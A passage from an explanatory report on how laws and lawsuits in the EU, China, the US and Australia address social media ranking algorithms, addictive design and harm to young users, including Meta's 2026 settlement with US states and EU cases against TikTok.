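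Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that services would have to let users turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that could reasonably be foreseen to do so. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks as examples. A regulator might argue that a formula tuned to viewing time is also such a feature. But a formula is harder to turn off than autoplay, because something else then has to order the posts.

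The proposal would also make explicit that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). EU consumer law protects such decisions from unfair influence, so a regulator could treat a trick that keeps someone scrolling much like one that gets them to buy something.

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much work to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to be able to opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it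 is weak evidence of what the public wants. The comparison with cookie banners is more persuasive, because companies made cookie consent difficult to navigate and people came to blame the law.

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, is among the critics who reject the category altogether. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that books and television hold people's attention too. But researchers don't need a diagnosis to find out whether people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. The screen-time experiment showed this, though it couldn't show which features to regulate.

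### China's off switch and interest tags

Since 1 March 2022, rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies have required apps to offer users either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off (Article 17). If a user turns it off, the app must stop providing algorithmic recommendations immediately. Companies must also let users choose or delete the tags about them used for recommendations, and publish the basic principles and main workings of their systems.

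The worried user could use the right to delete tags to remove "illness" and keep everything else. This works well if the system picks videos by tag. With a model like Phoenix, deleting the tag would have little effect unless the company also removed the illness videos from the user's history or set the model to ignore them.

There is little evidence on compliance. Large apps such as Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app) and the shopping app Taobao added switches in 2022. The government also publishes a register of algorithms, with short descriptions that omit the weights. In November 2024 the same agencies began a campaign telling platforms not to force users to pick interest tags or try to hook them with very similar content. The campaign suggests that the agencies still saw problems more than two years after the rules began, but it doesn't show how well the switches work. Fines under the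 rules themselves run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which is trivial for a large company.

The rules go further than Articles 27 and 38 in regulating what a ranking system optimises for. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they require platforms to promote "mainstream" values and feature suitable content prominently. These requirements give the state a say in the ranking objective. Users can turn off the personalised feed but can't change the values it promotes.

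### Minors' feeds in New York and California

New York and California have passed laws that restrict personalised feeds for minors but not for adults. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bans "addictive feeds" for anyone under 18 unless a parent consents. The ban starts 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025. California passed a similar law, SB 976, in September 2024. It first covered users a company knew to be minors. From 1 January 2027, the law as passed also requires companies to take reasonable steps to establish who is an adult.

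Despite the name, neither law defines an addictive feed by whether people get addicted to it, or by what it optimises. In broad terms, a feed counts if it selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device. There are exceptions, for example for accounts the user has chosen to follow and for posts they have searched for. The table applies New York's definition to four invented feeds for a 15-year-old:

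| Feed | What it rewards | "Addictive" under the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Videos picked from the teenager's viewing history | Viewing time | Yes |
| Videos picked from the teenager's past "worth my time" ratings | Predicted satisfaction | Yes |
| The videos that hold all users longest | Viewing time | No |
| Newest posts from followed accounts | Nothing | No |

The second feed may well be better for the teenager than the third, but a company needs a parent's consent only for the second. The definition has a practical advantage, since it is easier for a regulator to check which data a feed uses than whether the feed is good for children. A parent's consent brings back the usual feed, so the parent can accept or refuse the company's formula but can't change it.

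Companies have challenged these restrictions as violations of free speech. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued California, arguing that platforms exercise editorial judgement when they choose posts, just as newspapers do when they choose articles. The US Supreme Court had already accepted part of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It said a platform's feed is protected expression when the platform applies its own standards about content, but did not decide whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is also protected.

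In September 2025, a federal appeals court left California's restriction on feeds in place. The judges held that whether a feed is expression depends on the facts of each platform's algorithm, so NetChoice couldn't argue the point on behalf of all its members. However, they blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits in November 2025.

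These cases depend on whether a feed's ranking is the company's own expression, and companies often describe the ranking differently to their users. A company that says its feed merely reflects what people do weakens its claim to be expressing anything. It has a better argument if it points to the ranking formula, since someone chose the weights. When Nikita Bier called the low ranking of paywalled links organic, he played down the kind of choice that a lawyer defending the feed as speech would want to emphasise. The speech argument could also obstruct a law that gave users control of the weights, because a company could say that the state was forcing it to publish someone else's ranking.

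### Australia's choice of default

Australia already bans children under 16 from holding accounts on the largest platforms. In September 2026 its government published a draft law that would give older users a choice of feed, and Parliament passed the legislation on 25 November (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026). Under the "My Feed, My Way" plan, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask whether they want their default feed to show personalised recommendations or posts from accounts they follow (AP, *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out*, 2026). The choice would hold each time they signed in, and the government has announced a 12-month transition (GeekRadar, *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands*, 2026). The draft set penalties of up to A$109.2 million.

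Because the platform has to ask, the choice will also reach people who would never have found the setting. But most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, in which people get personalised recommendations only if they ask for them, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). The difference matters most for people who dismiss the notice without reading it.

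Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*. A feed of followed accounts still has rules about what to include and in what order, and users can only choose between two modes the platform has defined. The draft left the required tools to be specified later. Unless the final rules also set the order of posts, a platform could limit a feed to friends' posts and still rank them by predicted replies.

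Angus and colleagues also point out that a recommender system can protect people. YouTube has worked with outside experts to spread out videos that may harm teenagers who watch many of them, such as make-up videos. Australians under 16 can no longer have the accounts that offer this protection. For adults, the three researchers would prefer feeds in which people name the sources they value or control the ranking objectives more directly.

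### Which laws reach the objective?

The laws and proposals use four main approaches, and some combine them:

| Approach | Where | What it changes | Does it reach the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU (Article 27), China | What users know about the ranking | No |
| Off switch | EU (Article 38), China, Australia | Whether the feed uses a profile or recommends strangers' posts | Only by letting users leave the personalised feed |
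| Protective default | New York, California; proposed in the EU's KIDS Act | What minors see unless an exception applies | Mostly not |
| Lasting correction | EU guidelines on minors; the Dutch orders, for the choice of feed | How long a user's decision holds | Only where the guidelines put deliberate signals first |

Lasting correction would help the worried user most, because it could remove the illness videos without removing everything else. An off switch would also remove recommendations they like, and the old feed would still have some influence through the accounts they had followed. Neither correction nor an off switch helps people who never open the settings, but defaults do. Disclosure alone wouldn't change the feed, though it might help users decide whether to leave it.

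Lawmakers have reasons not to regulate the formula itself. A rule that capped the weight of a reply would soon be out of date, because companies often change their models and weights. Companies could also get round it by having the model predict something similar to replies under another name. Writing the weights into law would also give a government the power over feeds that Fukuyama and his colleagues warned against.

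A law could avoid these problems by letting users choose. Article 38 already requires one option without profiling, and a similar article could require one option in which users set some of the weights, as they do on MySky. The company would have to explain what each slider rewards and keep the settings until the user changed them. It would still choose which predictions to offer and which feed to show by default, and it could neglect an option that brought in less advertising. Regulators would therefore need to check that moving a slider changes the order of posts, which they could do with matched test accounts like those in the TikTok audit.

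## Who answers for the harm a ranking system does?

A right to choose another feed is little help to someone a feed has already harmed. Suppose the worried user had kept watching illness videos for months and developed an anxiety disorder. The videos were accurate, and doctors made many of them. A model correctly predicted that the user would watch them to the end. Engineers had given viewing time a high weight because daily visits rose when they tested it on other people, and a manager had approved the change. None of these people meant to harm this user or knew that the user existed.

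It makes little sense to blame the doctors who post the explainers, because one video does hardly any harm and they can't see what the viewer watched before it or will watch next. If the harm comes from seeing three hundred such videos in a row, only the platform puts that sequence together. This is a good reason to consider the company's responsibility first, though the company can answer that it was responding to the user's own choices.

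Proving that the feed caused one person's illness is harder. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million teenagers with the usual feed become depressed in a year, and that 900 would have become depressed with a gentler feed (invented figures). The usual feed then accounts for 100 cases, but nobody can tell which ones. For any one of the 1,000 teenagers, the chance that the feed made the difference is 10%, and a civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than false. On these figures alone, all 1,000 would lose their cases. The feed would have to more than double the rate of depression before the statistics alone could prove one person's case.

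A lawyer can add evidence about the individual, such as medical records and hours of use. A government can act on the 100 extra cases without identifying the victims, which is partly why states and regulators have obtained more than individuals have.

Companies are in the best position to measure such harm because they can run experiments on their users, but these experiments can also make them look more responsible for it. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld some changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody can know whether those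 changes would have saved him, and without a control group TikTok couldn't have learned whether they worked. But a company that tests a safety measure this way has already recognised the risk and is choosing which users remain exposed to it.

### Is ranking the company's own conduct?

In the United States, many of these cases depend on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a lie about you, you can sue the user but usually not Facebook. The law doesn't mention recommendations, and Congress passed it a decade before the News Feed existed.

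Courts have described ranking in three ways, with different results:

| A court treats the ranking as | Does Section 230 block the lawsuit? | Does the right to free speech protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing other people's posts | Usually | Often |
| The company's own speech | No | Possibly |
| A product feature that can cause harm whatever the posts say | No | Less likely |

For years, courts mostly took the first view. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim that Facebook had helped Hamas by recommending its posts, reasoning that publishers arrange and display content. In 2023, the Supreme Court decided a similar case against Google without ruling on Section 230.

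*Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 ruling that a feed can be a platform's own protected expression, gave people suing platforms a new argument. Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used it in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, had died after trying a dangerous "challenge" from a video that TikTok put in her For You feed. The court reasoned that if choosing videos is TikTok's own expression, the recommendation is TikTok's speech. Section 230 protects platforms only from claims over information that others provide, so it didn't block her mother's claim. The court said the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching. It allowed the case to continue without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

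The argument has two weaknesses. *Moody* expressly left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is expression, and TikTok's feed is largely of that kind. A choice can also be both expression and publishing, as when a newspaper editor shows what she thinks matters by picking which readers' letters to print. Section 230 protects companies from being treated as publishers of other people's words. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), an appeals court in Virginia again held that sorting posts is part of publishing, and rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The answer therefore still depends on where someone sues.

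The Virginia court's reading fits the wording of the law better, but it leaves a gap in responsibility. In its suit against California's restrictions on feeds, Meta (2025) argues that its "expressive choices" affect every feed of other people's posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. When dozens of states sued Meta over harm to children, it tried to have all their claims dismissed under Section 230, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief against Meta on this point. If both arguments succeeded, lawmakers couldn't regulate the ranking because it is Meta's speech, and injured people couldn't sue over it because the posts are someone else's.

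### The Los Angeles verdict

Families have mostly tried to avoid this dispute by suing over the design of the apps. In *Lemmon v. Snap* in 2021, an appeals court allowed the parents of boys who died in a speeding car to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court allowed the claim because it concerned a feature Snap had built, not anything users had posted.

Ranking is hard to separate from content because all it produces is an order of posts. In November 2023 the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles many of the lawsuits that families and school districts have brought against social media companies, held that Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, barred claims of defective design based on algorithms that promote addictive use. She let claims about weak parental controls and age checks continue. In California's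 state courts, the judge in a parallel group of cases allowed negligence claims because the apps' design could have caused harm regardless of what the plaintiffs had watched.

In one of those state cases, a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for damage to a young woman's mental health. She says her addiction to their apps began in childhood. The companies asked for a new trial or a judgment overriding the jury (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026)). The judge refused in June and left the $6 million award in place (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

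This plaintiff won despite the statistical problem, because the jury heard evidence about her own life and California law requires only that a company's negligence be a substantial factor in the harm, not its sole cause. But engineers can't tell from a verdict on an app's design as a whole which part to change. Removing autoplay, sending fewer notifications or lowering the weight on viewing time might each have made a difference to her, and the jury didn't have to choose between them.

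The sum is tiny for either company, but the case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar lawsuits are worth. Thousands of these are pending, and 2,000 awards of this size would total $12 billion.

### What Meta agreed to in August 2026

The states' own case against Meta came to trial before Gonzalez Rogers on 18 August. They alleged that Meta had misled the public about the risks of its apps, built features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that four states went first and were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties. Meta settled on 26 August without admitting liability, and the judge approved the agreement soon afterwards.

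Under the text of the multistate settlement, Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Meta and EPIC use a figure of about $18 billion, which appears to include a separate agreement with Texas. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) counts that agreement in the same total. About $5.3 billion depends on Google and TikTok each adopting a daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and paying a matching amount. The maximum averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion.

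For users under 18 in the participating states, the main changes are:

- a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram together, which only a parent can lift
- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours, apart from private messages and alerts about safety or account security
- hidden counts of likes and reactions
- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use
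- a switch that turns autoplay off.

Most of the terms last ten years, but Meta has committed to the daily limit and the night-time block for only five years unless its rivals join. If they do, the limit falls to one hour per app and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years and report to the states.

The clause on ranking is narrower and requires Meta to offer teenagers an optional feed of posts from accounts they follow, in time order. Meta must tell them about it with a neutral prompt within 10 days of identifying a new teen account, and again every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Someone who joined at 13 and never turned them off would see about 20 prompts before turning 18. Teenagers start with the personalised feed unless their parents make the time-ordered one the default.

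The states and Meta describe the agreement differently. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) refers to "massive transformations" and to features known to be harmful. It says the optional feed doesn't use an algorithm to target teenagers with content meant to keep them endlessly scrolling, which implies that the feed most teenagers will still see does. Meta (2026) presents the terms as an extension of the protections it introduced for teenagers in 2024 and as a standard for the industry. It argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, so the limits will work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. The concern is reasonable, since people in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment spent more time on rival apps when their feeds became less engaging. Meta would also lose less business to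 its rivals if they had the same limits.

EPIC calls the commitments an improvement but says they leave the underlying system "substantially intact". Meta can still use records of teenagers' behaviour to work out what keeps them in the app, and many of the required features resemble ones it already claimed to offer. EPIC would prefer a rule that, by default, lets platforms shape anyone's feed using only data about preferences the person has expressed, though adults could opt in to the use of other data.

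EPIC is right about the feed, but the time limit may still weaken Meta's incentive to hold the heaviest users. If a teenager would otherwise watch for three hours, a more gripping feed can't gain Meta any minutes beyond the second hour. For a teenager who watches for 40 minutes, each extra minute is worth as much to Meta as before. EPIC's own proposal wouldn't necessarily change the goal either because, like Article 38 in the EU, it restricts the data the formula uses, not what the formula rewards.

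Calvert reports another objection, that a legislature could never have imposed some of these changes because they would violate free speech. A settlement avoids that obstacle because the company agrees to the terms. That also meant the states could get only what Meta would accept, and Meta kept its formula.

### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for harm before anyone sues. Under Article 34, they must assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of their services. These risks include the spread of illegal content and serious harm to elections, public health, minors or mental well-being. Companies must consider how their recommender systems affect each risk. They must also do an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

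Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, and lists testing and adapting recommender systems as an example. Under Article 37, each company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion isn't wholly positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must later publish its risk assessment and the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

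These duties suit statistical harm, because nobody has to prove that a feed injured a particular person. But the company writes the assessment itself and pays the auditor. The act also sets no limit on how many sad videos a feed can show in a row, so an auditor can more easily check whether a company followed a procedure than whether the feed is safe. The European Commission, which enforces these articles, therefore has to do much of the checking.

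Its cases on ranking and addictive design concern three companies:

| Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised recommender system | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
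| X | Risks from its recommender system, including the move to one based on Grok | Investigation widened in January 2026 |

A preliminary finding is an accusation, and the company may examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before the Commission decides. A fine can reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns a separate case about scam advertisements.

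In February, the European Commission concluded that TikTok's screen-time tools do little because users can easily dismiss them, and that its parental controls demand too much time and skill from parents. It said TikTok should disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, Euronews reported a similar Commission case against Meta (*EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

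The November finding deals more directly with the ranking. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that the Commission accuses TikTok of breaching Article 34 by failing to assess properly how its system can lead people into harmful sequences of videos, and Article 35 by failing to take effective measures. Officials told Martin and other journalists that they had chosen to study videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". Such videos may be harmless one at a time but become damaging through repetition. By focusing on them, the Commission places responsibility for the harm on the platform, because the people who make the videos don't decide how often a viewer sees similar ones.

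The Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. It found that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "Not interested" button stops working after a while. The last finding partly matches the relapses in Kaplan and colleagues' audit. Officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which is sensible, but other researchers can't yet check the results.

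Most importantly, the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. That would change what the ranking formula optimises for. Officials said they knew of no regulator that had brought such a case before.

TikTok could still satisfy the Commission with much less. Article 35 requires effective measures but doesn't prescribe a formula, so TikTok might offer to cap similar videos and keep ranking the rest by viewing time. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) argues that real reform will need binding design rules as well as cases like this one. The effect of such rules will probably depend heavily on their wording. Officials told Martin that the proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A formula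 that gave 99% of its weight to viewing time and 1% to survey answers would arguably comply.

### Money, features, audits or a new goal

| Route | Money | Features | Audits | Ranking goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's lawsuit (Los Angeles) | $6 million to the plaintiff, under appeal | None ordered | None | Unchanged |
| States' lawsuit and settlement | Up to $17.1 billion to the states | Time limits, night-time block, optional time-ordered feed | Yearly for five years | Unchanged |
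| EU enforcement | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Measures that reduce the risk | Yearly, for every very large platform | The Commission has asked TikTok to change it |

Only the first route directly pays a person who says the app harmed them. The agreement allows the states to spend their money on services such as a suicide and crisis line but does not require any of the uses it lists, according to PPC Land. Someone in the EU who wants compensation has to sue separately under national law.

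An audit's usefulness depends on the promises it checks. Meta's auditor can check whether the night-time block works and whether the prompts arrive on time, but Meta made no promise about the ranking formula for the auditor to check.

Money could change the goal indirectly, depending on how the payments work. Meta's annual instalments to the states won't change if its feed becomes calmer or more gripping, so they give engineers no reason to alter a weight. The prospect of further lawsuits does give them a reason, if the company expects a more gripping feed to lead to more of them. Large fines could have the same effect. Stokel-Walker notes that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so a fine of 6% would be about $11 billion. But a company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The day before Meta settled, lawyers for the states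 showed the court a 2023 presentation on how the company responds to regulation, in which one slide read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The Instagram product designer who had co-written the presentation said he didn't remember writing that slide.
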